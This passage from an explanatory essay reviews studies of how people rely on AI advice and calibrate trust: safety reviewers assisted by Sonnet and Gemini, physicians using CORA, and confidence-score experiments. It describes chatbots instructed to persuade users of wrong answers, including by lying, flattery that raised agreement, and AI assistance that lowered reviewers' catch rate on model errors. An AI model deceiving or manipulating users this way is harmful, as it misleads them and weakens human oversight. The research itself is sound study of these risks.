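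Among nine quiz teams, the better players were not better at using AI. One strong team rejected too much correct help, one weak team accepted too many wrong answers, and teams of middling skill struck the best balance between the two. Nine teams are too few to establish a pattern, but the results resemble those for dermatologists and ear specialists.

On another type of question, AI teammates could answer without consulting anyone, and players could mute them for the rest of the game. In one game, an AI heard the start of a question about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the AI. A muted AI still made suggestions on questions that the team discussed, so players could use its knowledge without trusting its judgement about when to answer. Eight of the nine teams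 gained points by muting, but teams muted too late in 73% of cases and too early in another 18%, by about ten questions on average.

The competition was unlike most workplaces. Players competed for fun, discussed the answers with each other, and faced questions that the organisers had written to exploit known weaknesses of AI. They also saw how their AI teammates performed over several rounds and became better at choosing between these teammates when the AIs disagreed.

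### Reviewers whose average hardly changed

Developers employ people to check AI output for false claims, deception and unsafe plans. As the material gets longer and harder, developers may want to give these reviewers an AI assistant. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 such outputs. The reviewers came from a pool of people who do AI tasks online, so they were used to the work but not specialists in the subjects.

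One group of reviewers worked alone. A second group chose from three possible answers by Claude Sonnet, shown in random order with a short rationale for each. A third group worked through the task in steps with Gemini, which filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the reviewer. For each item, the researchers took the most common answer of three reviewers. That answer was right 62.5% of the time without assistance, 61.7% with Sonnet's suggestions and 64.5% with Gemini's steps.

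Shi and colleagues also divided the items by whether the model, working alone, had got them right. Assistance raised the reviewers' accuracy on items that the models got right and lowered it on items that they got wrong. On items that Sonnet got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7% without assistance to 20.6% with it. For Gemini, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The averages changed little because the gains and losses, weighted by their shares of the items, largely offset each other.

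| | Sonnet's suggestions | Gemini's steps |
|---|---|---|
| Share of items the model got wrong | 34.7% | 36.6% |
| Change in reviewers' accuracy on these | −16.1 points | −14.4 points |
| Effect on the average | −5.6 points | −5.3 points |
| Share of items the model got right | 65.3% | 63.4% |
| Change in reviewers' accuracy on these | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |
| Effect on the average | +4.8 points | +7.3 points |
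| Total change in the average | −0.8 points | +2.0 points |

The two effects are not equally valuable. A reviewer who agrees with a correct model adds little, because the reviewer's main job is to catch the model's errors. Out of 1,000 items, unassisted reviewers gave the right answer on about 127 that Sonnet got wrong, while reviewers who had its suggestions did so on only about 71. A company that looked only at average accuracy would hardly notice this drop.

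Offering several answers did not solve the problem. In a set of items about lying, Sonnet sometimes ranked a wrong answer first when another of its suggestions was right. In those cases, only 11% of the reviewers who picked a suggestion picked the right one. The wrong answer itself probably convinced them, since they could not see Sonnet's ranking and so were not deferring to it.

Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational, meaning that they do not establish that the assistance caused the changes. An item counted as right or wrong according to the model's separate answer, which could differ from the advice that reviewers saw. On some factual questions, the models could search for information only when working alone. Still, the same pattern appeared with two models and two quite different kinds of assistance.

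### When knowledge helps

Users who form their own answer before seeing the advice have something to compare it with. The quiz teams did this, while the radiologists in the mammography experiment saw the suggestion before committing to an answer. This may partly explain why the quiz teams were much harder to mislead, but the tasks differed in too many other ways to be sure. A first answer is not always necessary, since the very experienced readers of brain scans looked at the software's markings first and still dismissed its false alarms.

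Users also need enough confidence to keep a first answer, and that confidence has to vary with how likely that answer is to be right. The quiz players kept the answers they were sure of and gave up the others, while the dermatologists kept nearly all of theirs.

Experts can also catch an error only if it looks wrong to them. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 46 dermatology physicians and CORA, a language-model system that supports its answers with passages from guidelines and a textbook. The physicians answered each question alone, saw CORA's answer, judged whether the passages supported it, and then kept or changed their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They adopted 64.3% of the helpful advice and resisted 64.6% of the harmful advice, so they were much better at telling the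 two apart than the dermatologists who judged skin lesions.

However, their resistance to CORA's wrong answers depended heavily on the passages. They kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no support for CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one passage supported it. These are small numbers, and the physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those already inclined to accept it may have read the passages more generously. The physicians were checking the evidence, as careful users should, but a passage about the right disease and drug can seem to support an answer without containing the fact that would settle the question.

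## Chatbot advisers that argue for wrong answers: what users learn with and without feedback

The physicians who used CORA could compare its answers with passages from a guideline. People who ask a chatbot a question often have only its explanation to judge the answer by, and a language model can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied whether people come to distrust a chatbot that keeps misleading them. They controlled how often the chatbot was right in four experiments. In the first three, they also controlled whether users learned if its answers were right.

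### Five conversations with an adviser

In the first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-option questions and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions covered physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and many had counterintuitive answers. For example, if a person in a canoe floating in a swimming pool drops a rock overboard, the pool's water level goes down. The students got 49% right, about what they would have scored by guessing.

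Each student then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" and answered them again. The adviser was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired. Jones and colleagues gave it an answer to defend in each conversation and instructed it to persuade the student, by lying if that helped. They warned the students only that the adviser might not always be correct.

In the first four conversations, the adviser defended the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. Students learned the right answer after each conversation. In the fifth, the adviser always argued against the student's answer to a question the student had been unsure about, and the adviser was equally likely to be right or wrong. In that conversation, 95% of students agreed with the adviser if it had been right in all four earlier conversations, 80% if it had been right in half, and 61% if it had always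 been wrong.

The second experiment, with 128 students, was identical except that nobody told them the right answers. On the last question, 90%, 88% and 89% of students in the three conditions agreed with the adviser, so four wrong answers in a row had not made them less likely to follow it.

Feedback clearly helped, but even with it students relied on the poor adviser far too much. A student who starts with an open mind about the adviser, counting one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, would estimate its accuracy at 1/6 after four real failures. The students' average confidence on the last question corresponds to about a 60% chance of being right. By the formula given earlier for a doctor and an AI system that disagree, the adviser would be right in only 12% of disagreements, but the students sided with it in 61%. Jones and colleagues estimate that students this unsure of their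 answers would have switched about 40% of the time by chance.

Talking to the adviser also made students much more confident. Across the three groups that received feedback, average confidence on the last question rose from 21% before the conversation to 76% after it. Accuracy went from 51% to 47%, which is unsurprising because the adviser was right half the time.

### Errors that nobody forgave because nobody noticed them

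Students who went on following the poor adviser without feedback might seem very forgiving, but they had little chance to notice its errors.

For the first four conversations, Jones and colleagues picked two questions that the student had confidently got right and two that the student had confidently got wrong. The poor adviser argued against the two right answers and agreed with the two wrong ones. The good adviser did the reverse. With either adviser, the student saw two agreements and two disagreements.

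Users can normally learn something from how often an adviser agrees with them. On questions with two options, if the user is right with probability *h*, the adviser with probability *a*, and their errors are independent, they agree on a share of questions equal to

$$ha + (1-h)(1-a).$$

A user who is right 80% of the time will agree with a perfect adviser on 80% of questions, but on only 50% with an adviser that guesses and 20% with one that is always wrong. The rate of agreement is therefore a clue to the adviser's accuracy. If the user is right only half the time (*h* = 0.5), the rate is 50% whatever the adviser's accuracy. Jones and colleagues deliberately removed this clue. They cite two earlier experiments in which people learned without feedback how good an adviser was, but those people could use clues of this kind.

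The second experiment is therefore a hard test, and its results may not apply to people who ask a chatbot about their own field. It more closely resembles asking about an unfamiliar subject, where people's own guesses are little better than chance.

Students could still judge the adviser's arguments to some extent. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first conversation, it persuaded them 88% of the time if it was defending the right answer and 54% if it was defending the wrong one. Over all four conversations, the poor adviser won 53% of its disagreements and the good adviser 83%. A typical student already shared two of the poor adviser's four errors, was talked into a third and rejected only one. With the good adviser, students rejected only about one right answer for every three of them. The two advisers' records would therefore have looked quite similar to anyone who didn't know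 the right answers.

The one error that students resisted did affect their opinion of the adviser. In a survey after the last conversation, they rated the poor adviser 4.0 out of 7 for how often it had been wrong, and the good one 3.0. Yet they relied on both equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that students may have felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. That is reasonable after a single disagreement, especially about a puzzle with a counterintuitive answer, but it becomes a problem when the user treats repeated disagreements as isolated cases.

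Even with feedback, students' stated willingness to follow the poor adviser did not match their behaviour. In the first experiment, they rated their likelihood of following it in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7 on average, yet 61% had just adopted its answer. A user can evidently distrust an adviser in general and still find its latest argument convincing.

These students also could not tell why the adviser was wrong. They rated honest error and deliberate deception about equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7), although the adviser was following instructions to mislead them. The distinction matters for calibration because users can avoid asking an honest adviser about its weak subjects, but a deceptive adviser may be accurate until it has a reason to lie.

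### How reliance changed from one conversation to the next

Most students followed the adviser from the start, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to be wary until it had proved itself. In the first experiment, where students received feedback, the poor adviser won 56% of its disagreements in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. That share fell from 77% to 54% for the adviser that was right half the time, and rose from 80% to 95% for the good one. Without feedback, the share did not change systematically in any group.

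Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in language models and then lose it. These figures measure reliance, not trust, but the pattern resembles what Dietvorst and colleagues found with a forecasting model, which people were willing to use until they saw its errors. The forecasting model only produced numbers, whereas a chatbot can argue its case again after each error. This may be why so many students still sided with the chatbot after four errors.

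### Talking people out of answers they were sure of

Students were unsure about the last question in these two experiments, so they had little reason to resist the adviser. The third experiment, with 420 students, used the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%. The adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Jones and colleagues also randomly assigned students to receive feedback or not, which makes the comparison more reliable than one between two experiments run at different times. Half of the groups talked with the adviser as before. The others saw only a hint stating which answer was correct, with no argument.

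| Share of students who gave up their right answer | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, adviser always right before | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation, adviser always wrong before | 21% | 48% |
| Hint, always right before | 25% | 19% |
| Hint, always wrong before | 6% | 16% |

The adviser's record again mattered only when students received feedback. Without feedback, the adviser that had always been wrong did slightly better than the one that had always been right, but the difference was not significant. Students who had been almost certain of a correct answer gave it up in more than 40% of these conversations.

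When feedback had confirmed that the adviser was right four times, students were much more likely to follow its wrong advice than when they had no feedback (67% against 38%). With about 50 students in each group, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. It complicates the claim that trust is only lost, because a confirmed good record apparently can raise reliance when users start with strong beliefs. In the first two experiments, reliance had hardly any room to rise.

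Whether the 67% were too trusting depends on how much their own confidence was worth. If the ratings are taken at face value, a student who is 95% confident on this scale has a 97.5% chance of being right, and should keep that answer even against an adviser that has been right four times out of four. But feedback had also just shown these students that two of four answers they had felt sure of were wrong. If they concluded that their confidence meant nothing and put their own chance at 50%, the adviser would be right in 83% of disagreements, and following it was sensible. They had good reason to doubt themselves, since 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence across the experiments were wrong. Students learned from feedback about their own competence as well as the adviser's, but on this question what they learned misled them.

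Conversation persuaded 42% of students, compared with 17% for hints. But students seem to have used the adviser's record in much the same way in both cases. With feedback, a good record multiplied the odds of agreement by about eight in conversation and about five with hints, and Jones and colleagues found that the difference was not significant. They suggest that users learn how far to rely on a chatbot in the same way they learn to interpret any other signal, and that its arguments make it more persuasive whatever its record.

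Conversation did help students recognise false claims. During the first four conversations without feedback, the adviser won 81% of disagreements when it was defending a right answer and 48% when it was defending a wrong one. For hints, the figures were 25% and 32%. A false position is harder to defend against questions than to state. However, this protected only people who already had firm views, and people are more likely to ask a chatbot about things they are unsure of. Pooling the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that defending the truth gave the model an advantage of about 17 percentage points with users who were 90% confident in their own answer, but only one point with users who were 50% confident.

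Language models abandoned their assigned answer in 119 conversations, and that answer was wrong in 118 of them. A user who saw the adviser back down therefore had strong evidence that it had been arguing for a wrong answer. Ordinary chatbots are not instructed to defend a position, and backing down would be a much weaker sign from one that gives way whenever a user objects. When Jones and colleagues switched to a newer model, GPT-5, in the fourth experiment, it never backed down in 702 conversations, so users no longer had this sign.

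People who reported more study of physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly at the start but were not noticeably harder to persuade. Few of them were specialists, so this does not contradict the results for experienced radiologists. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on a questionnaire about enjoying effortful thinking were persuaded less often, by about four percentage points. Conversations in which the model flattered the user ended in agreement more often, but the researchers did not control when this happened, so they cannot say whether flattery was the cause.

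### Human advisers with the same task

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. Jones and colleagues recruited American adults online, and 263 of them received advice from either the model or another participant. Everyone got feedback, and each adviser was right in either all or half of the first four conversations. Over all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with the model 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. These figures include questions where the adviser supported what the person already believed. When people disagreed with their adviser in the first conversation, they adopted the model's answer 83% of the time and a human adviser's 50% of the time.

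The study compared GPT-5 with human advisers who were strangers rather than experts. These advisers had already answered the same difficult questions, and the researchers assigned them a side at random, so they argued against their own earlier answer about half the time. Their messages were a quarter as long as GPT-5's. Even when defending a right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5. One adviser claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall.

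People were probably responding to these differences more than to a belief that AI gives better advice. Nobody told them whether their adviser was human. Of those who talked to the model, 94% recognised it as an AI, but 53% of those with a human adviser also thought they were talking to an AI. That 53% were no easier to persuade than the rest.

On the last question, 90% of people agreed with the model when it had been right every time before, compared with 55% when it had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, which did not differ significantly. People noticed that the accurate human advisers had made fewer errors, but hardly relied on them any more. A poor explanation may have undone the trust that a human adviser had earned by being right. If so, a chatbot's fluent explanations both persuade people of its current answer and preserve the trust it earned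 from earlier correct ones.

Human advisers were much less convincing when they defended a wrong answer (33%) than a right one (65%). GPT-5's success rate fell only from 78% to 63%, a drop that narrowly missed significance. However, the size of the drop did not differ significantly between GPT-5 and the human advisers, so the experiment does not establish the worrying possibility that more skilful persuaders generally make false claims harder to recognise.

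All four experiments may overstate how easily people follow a chatbot. Participants earned nothing for being right, the models were instructed to persuade them, and most people find the questions hard. Three of the experiments also used students at a single American university. A real assistant is rarely meant to mislead its user, and its errors may come with weaker arguments. But five short conversations are far fewer than many people have with a chatbot in a week, and the experiments cannot show how reliance changes over months.

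The kind of feedback that worked is also rare outside a laboratory. People who follow a chatbot's dietary or financial advice may wait years for the result. A job application could be rejected because of the chatbot's advice, the applicant's experience or a stronger competitor. Some questions, such as what a friend meant by a remark, may never get a definite answer. In such cases, users have to judge the advice mainly by the quality of the chatbot's arguments.

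### When "I don't know" disappears

Participants in these experiments had to choose one of two answers. Outside a laboratory, people can also say they don't know, which is often the best response to a question they can't check. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people on how AI advice affects their use of this option.

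Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could leave any question blank or write that they didn't know. Some could consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, which got nearly all of these questions wrong. In the first experiment, people without access to the model declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people with access declined 6%. In a repeat that used stored answers from the model, the figures were 44% and 3%.

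In three further experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues offered some participants 10 cents for each right answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one. Declining to answer cost nothing. In the third experiment of the series that used the stored answers, participants saw a reminder of the payment rule with every question. The results of that experiment show where the additional errors came from.

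| Share of all questions | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 27.8% | 31.7% | 40.5% |
| AI available, no payment | 10.5% | 1.7% | 87.8% |
| No AI, payment | 26.9% | 40.7% | 32.4% |
| AI available, payment | 16.0% | 7.8% | 76.2% |

Without payment, access to the model raised the share of wrong answers by 47 percentage points. The share of "I don't know" answers fell by about 30 points and the share of right answers by 17, so some people must have given up a right answer they knew or could have guessed.

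Most participants seem to have copied the model. At most two of its 18 stored answers would have counted as right, so someone who copied it on every question would have scored no more than 11% on average. When participants could use the model and earned nothing for accuracy, those who saw its stored answers scored between 7% and 11%.

In the experiment that measured confidence, people with access to the model were more confident than people without it but got fewer questions right. People without the model rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100 on average and got 27.6% of the questions right, so their confidence was close to their accuracy. People with access to the model rated their confidence at 75.9 on average and got 10% right.

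Payment helped in part. In the experiment shown in the table, people consulted the model on 4.5 of the six questions when accuracy affected their pay, compared with 5.3 when it did not. They also got more answers right and declined to answer more often, though still far less often than people without the model. Under the payment rule, their answers would have cost them about 36 cents on average, compared with about 3 cents for people without the model and nothing for anyone who declined every question.

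The same thing happened in the last experiment, where participants did not ask for advice and the model's answer appeared automatically beside each question, much as AI summaries appear above search results. Without payment, 1% of answers were "I don't know", compared with 35% for people who saw no advice.

Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the model got wrong so that good advice couldn't explain why people answered more questions and felt more confident. The experiments therefore show that people accept an available answer even when it makes them less accurate.

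Because of the same choice, the drop in accuracy doesn't measure the effect of AI on ordinary questions. Marcoccia and colleagues also tried the six questions on newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which answered most of them correctly. Access to one of those models would probably have raised accuracy. The drop in "I don't know" answers also doesn't prove that participants were careless. Under the payment rule, it makes sense to answer whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, and without payment there is no penalty for a wrong guess. A person who has usually found AI models reliable could reasonably expect one to get the colour of a football shirt right. The participants went wrong by applying a general expectation to unusually difficult questions, and they had no feedback that could have corrected it.

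*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people solved reasoning problems, many with the option of consulting a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set up to be right on some problems and wrong on others. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without a chatbot when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also raised people's confidence, even after it had made errors. In another experiment, participants received both payment for right answers and feedback on each problem. They did better overall, but a wrong chatbot still lowered their accuracy.

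Feedback could help the students who talked to GPT-4.5 more when the adviser was always wrong, because they only had to learn to ignore it. With a chatbot that is sometimes right, users must also work out which answers to reject. Knowing that it got the last problem wrong doesn't help them much with the next one unless its errors follow a pattern. Most chatbot users are in this situation, and it helps explain why the adviser that was right half the time still persuaded 80% of the students in the first experiment.

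### Reactions to errors that users did notice

People outside the laboratory do catch some errors. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* reports a survey, run from December 2024 to January 2025, in which 68% of users had noticed a language model inventing something, 18% had not, and 14% were unsure. Asked how such inventions had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a slight loss and 31% a large loss.

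The 49% whose trust had not changed did not necessarily forgive an error. The percentages appear to cover all 187 users in the survey, so many of the 49% may never have noticed an invention. Others had expected errors from the start and had no reason to lower their trust, including one who had been "very skeptical from the beginning". Only people who noticed an unexpected error and still trusted the model as before would have forgiven it in the stricter sense, and the number of such people cannot be determined from the survey.

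Some people lost trust because the survey itself included an example of an invented answer, and a few participants had not known that language models make things up. One wrote that every answer AI had ever given them now made them feel insecure. Another had used ChatGPT to summarise many texts and wondered whether to stop using it. The chatbot had presumably made errors in some of those earlier answers too. These participants had kept trusting it because they did not know about such errors, so their trust was not a sign of forgiveness.

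People who lost trust did not always change their behaviour. One participant had become a bit suspicious but used ChatGPT as much as before. Others went back to search engines or used ChatGPT only as a supporting tool. These accounts are self-reported, and some participants who claimed to check everything also admitted accepting the chatbot's summaries without question.

People who had noticed chatbots inventing information most often said they could tell from the poor content. This suggests that they caught the clumsier errors and missed some of the well-written ones. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) found that even people evaluating chatbots' answers let more well-written errors pass as the tasks became denser. To help with this, one in five participants in the survey proposed that chatbots should always cite their sources, and several wanted a score showing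 the model's confidence in its answer.

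## Assistants that state how confident they are

A confidence score could help users who cannot judge a chatbot's explanation, because it would give them a reason to trust one answer more than another. Whether it helps depends on how accurate the score is and how people interpret it.

### What a confidence score is worth

An assistant's confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often the assistant is right. Of 100 answers given at 80% confidence, 80 should be right. If only 65 are right, the assistant is overconfident, and if 90 are right, it is underconfident. This is model confidence calibration, which is different from the user's trust calibration.

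Researchers often measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error. They group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of all answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{confidence}_m - \text{accuracy}_m\right|.$$

A confidence score with a low error is not necessarily useful. Suppose an assistant correctly answers 57 of 60 easy questions and 24 of 40 hard ones, or 81 out of 100 in all. For its user, acting on a wrong answer is ten times as bad as checking an answer, so it makes sense to check every answer with a confidence below 90%.

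| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Answers checked | Wrong answers accepted | Total cost, in checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on easy questions, 60% on hard ones | 0 | 40 | 3 | 70 |
| 81% on every question | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 95% on every question | 0.14 | 0 | 19 | 190 |

An assistant that is right 81% of the time and always states 81% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its user still has to check every answer. To save the user work, its scores must also tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Researchers call this discrimination and often measure it by the AUC, the chance that a random right answer has a higher score than a random wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If ties count as half, the AUC is 0.77 for the scores in the top row and 0.5 for the others.

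The user also has to read the score correctly. Someone who takes 60% to mean "probably fine" and checks nothing will accept all 19 wrong answers, even if the assistant's scores are accurate.

### Five confident errors in a betting game

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, studied what happens when reliable confidence scores suddenly become misleading. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a system's answer and its stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned the outcome. The researchers simulated the system and made up the facts behind the questions, so the score was the only clue.

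Normally the system was right 70% of the time. Its right answers had scores between 45% and 85%, and its wrong ones between 20% and 55%, so any answer above 55% was right and any below 45% was wrong. Someone who knew this could judge about 91% of the answers correctly. Participants who saw only answers scored this way judged 89% correctly, so they had learned from feedback to read the scores almost perfectly. An answer given at 60% was always right, so the scores were not strictly calibrated, although Dhuliawala and colleagues call them that.

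Another group saw ten normal answers, then five wrong answers with confidence scores between 70% and 100%, and then 45 more normal ones. These confident errors lowered the share of correct judgements to 78% and the average bet to 5 cents, compared with an average bet of 7 cents for people who saw no such errors. When the researchers compared each person's bets before and after the errors, they estimated a drop of 1.4 cents.

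For a third group, the five misleading answers were correct but had confidence scores between 10% and 40%. These participants reduced their bets much less than those who saw confident errors, yet earned almost as little. After the misleading answers, they earned 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 cents for those who saw confident errors and 5.2 cents for those who saw neither. Participants evidently penalized underconfidence less than their lost earnings warranted. But the game made both mistakes equally expensive. In ordinary use, a confident error can lead someone to act on false information, while an unconfident correct answer often leads only to an unnecessary check.

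The researchers also varied the number of confident errors. One error lowered bets by half a cent, which could be due to chance. After five errors, people's judgement recovered before their bets did. On the last 20 questions, they judged 90% of the answers correctly and bet 5.3 cents, compared with 92% and 6.8 cents for people who had seen no confident errors. Since they were betting on their own judgements of the system's answers, they seem to have lost trust in the scores as a guide. This was reasonable at first, when a third of the scores they had seen were badly misleading, but much less so after a long run of reliable ones. Trust also returned slowly in the laboratory experiments with automated aids.

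Confident errors in one subject also reduced trust in the other, though by less. When the errors occurred only in mathematics or only in trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents in the affected subject and by 0.53 cents in the other.

### Labels that pointed the wrong way

Participants in the betting game learned after every question whether the score had been misleading, and they had no answer of their own to defend. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), 184 people worked on 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. They answered each puzzle alone, saw a simulated AI system's advice labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and then answered again. The advice was right for half the puzzles, while people in a pilot study had solved about 26% alone.

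For eight puzzles, the label matched the advice, showing high confidence for a right answer or low confidence for a wrong one. For seven, the label was misleading because it showed the reverse, and for the other five it showed medium confidence. Advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the label matched and by 2 points when it was misleading.

| | High confidence | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
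| Giving up a right answer for wrong advice, against keeping it | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Keeping a wrong answer despite right advice, against switching | 0.53 | 1.44 | 5.96 |
| Perceived usefulness, from 1 to 4 | 2.48 | 2.24 | 1.87 |

The figures in the top two rows are odds ratios, and a value above 1 means that people chose the harmful option more often than the good one. High confidence made people more likely to accept wrong advice, although most of those who started with the right answer kept it. Low confidence had a larger effect, leading most people who started with a wrong answer to reject correct advice.

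Participants could have produced Fregosi and colleagues' results just by following the AI's confidence labels. The researchers suggest that participants may have sensed when the AI's confidence did not fit its answers, but the results don't require this explanation. Wrong advice counted as calibrated exactly when its label was low, so comparing calibrated with miscalibrated wrong advice is the same as comparing low with high labels, and the figures are identical (0.14 and 0.46). Over the whole experiment, the high and low labels matched whether the advice was correct in just 8 of 15 cases, so participants would have lost little by ignoring them.

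Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap between 20 points and 2. The labels were also more extreme than real ones. Advice with a fitting label was always right at high confidence and always wrong at low confidence, whereas a well-calibrated assistant is sometimes wrong even when its confidence is high.

### What a model knows and what its readers notice

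Most chatbot answers don't state how confident the model is, so users have to infer it from the wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared users' impressions with the probabilities that language models internally assign to their answers. The study used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all of which are now old. Across several experiments, 301 people read the models' answers to test and trivia questions and estimated how likely each was to be right.

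The models' internal probabilities distinguished right from wrong answers fairly well, with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not convey.

People also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. The choice of questions may have exaggerated this, because the researchers selected questions across the whole range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. People used to better performance might reasonably have expected higher accuracy.

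Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were correct. Some answers were a single statement, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]", with a median length of nine words. Others added a short explanation (24 to 34 words) or a long one (64 to 115). Confidence rose with each increase in length, but the AUC of people's estimates was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for single statements. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that training contributes to the problem, because developers train models on human preferences and people prefer detailed explanations.

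People's estimates of the models' accuracy were lowest when a model wrote that it was "not sure", higher when it was "somewhat sure", and highest when it was "sure". The researchers varied this wording independently of the models' internal confidence, then estimated the effect of honest wording by analysing only the cases where the two happened to match. In those cases, people's estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

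But people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. They could tell from the honest wording which answers to doubt, but they didn't know enough to find better ones. A confidence score is therefore most useful to someone who can look the answer up or ask somebody else.

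### What "likely" means

Even honest wording can mislead if the user and the model attach different probabilities to the same word. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared language models' interpretations of 17 expressions of uncertainty with those of 123 people in an earlier survey. GPT-4 differed significantly from people on 12 of them. The median estimates for "likely" were 15 percentage points apart, but those for "almost certain" and "about even" were the same. In a Fortune article about the research, *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (2026), Kejriwal gives the example of a model that uses "likely" to mean 80% when a reader assumes about 65%.

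With that gap, a user who checks every answer below 75% would check one that the model rates as good enough to use. The same kind of gap is more dangerous at low probabilities. If a model calls a side effect "unlikely" and the word stands for a higher probability than the doctor assumes, the doctor will underestimate the risk.

The 15-point gap between 80% and 65% comes from GPT-4, a model released in 2023, though the figures have become a headline about chatbots in general. Tang and colleagues tested how models interpret words, so their results do not show that 80% of the things GPT-4 calls likely are true.

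Newer models come closer to human usage. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 11 expressions and compared the results with averages from 20 older studies of people. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people but gave most of them somewhat higher probabilities. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at about 37%. The average gap for "likely" must therefore be smaller than 14 points. The comparison with GPT-4 is rough, however, because the two studies used different human benchmarks.

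People also disagree about what words like "possible" mean. Some take it to mean a chance close to zero and others close to 50%, so no definition would suit everyone. Numbers don't entirely solve this problem, since Fregosi and colleagues point out that some studies count 75% as high confidence and others as medium.

Small changes in phrasing may also affect how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers 96% of the time after "I am certain it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 4% after "I'm not sure, maybe it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, so each probably rests on about 25 judgements. The difference between 68% and 52% could therefore be chance, but the difference between 96% and 4% is far too large to be.

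### How far current scores can be trusted

Users in 2026 still have good reason not to take a language model's stated confidence at face value. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) describes models as often overconfident, even where their accuracy is questionable. The broadest comparison, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), covers 80 models and finds that high accuracy does not guarantee reliable confidence. The models' confidence was more reliable on reasoning tasks than on tasks that depend heavily on knowledge, which is a problem for people who use chatbots to look up facts.

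Researchers disagree about which estimate of a model's own accuracy is most reliable. In the comparison of 80 models, confidence expressed in words was consistently more reliable than stated percentages or the probabilities the model assigns to its output. But Petridis and colleagues cite a review by Steyvers and Peters that found stated confidence less reliable than internal probabilities and more prone to overconfidence. The best method may depend on the model, the task and how researchers convert words into numbers.

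Discrimination seems to be the harder problem. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that models can estimate their average error rate well without knowing which particular answers are wrong. Developers who use a well-calibrated score to filter out errors therefore lose many correct answers too. In the example at the start of this section, withholding every answer given at 60% confidence would remove 16 wrong answers but also 24 right ones.

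Better models do not automatically make errors easier to find. A model that is right 97% of the time could state 97% confidence in every answer and be perfectly calibrated, but its users would not know which 3% of answers were wrong. Asking again does not always help. *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, from the MIT Jameel Clinic, explains that repeating a question measures how consistent a model's answers are, and a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

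### The price of admitting doubt

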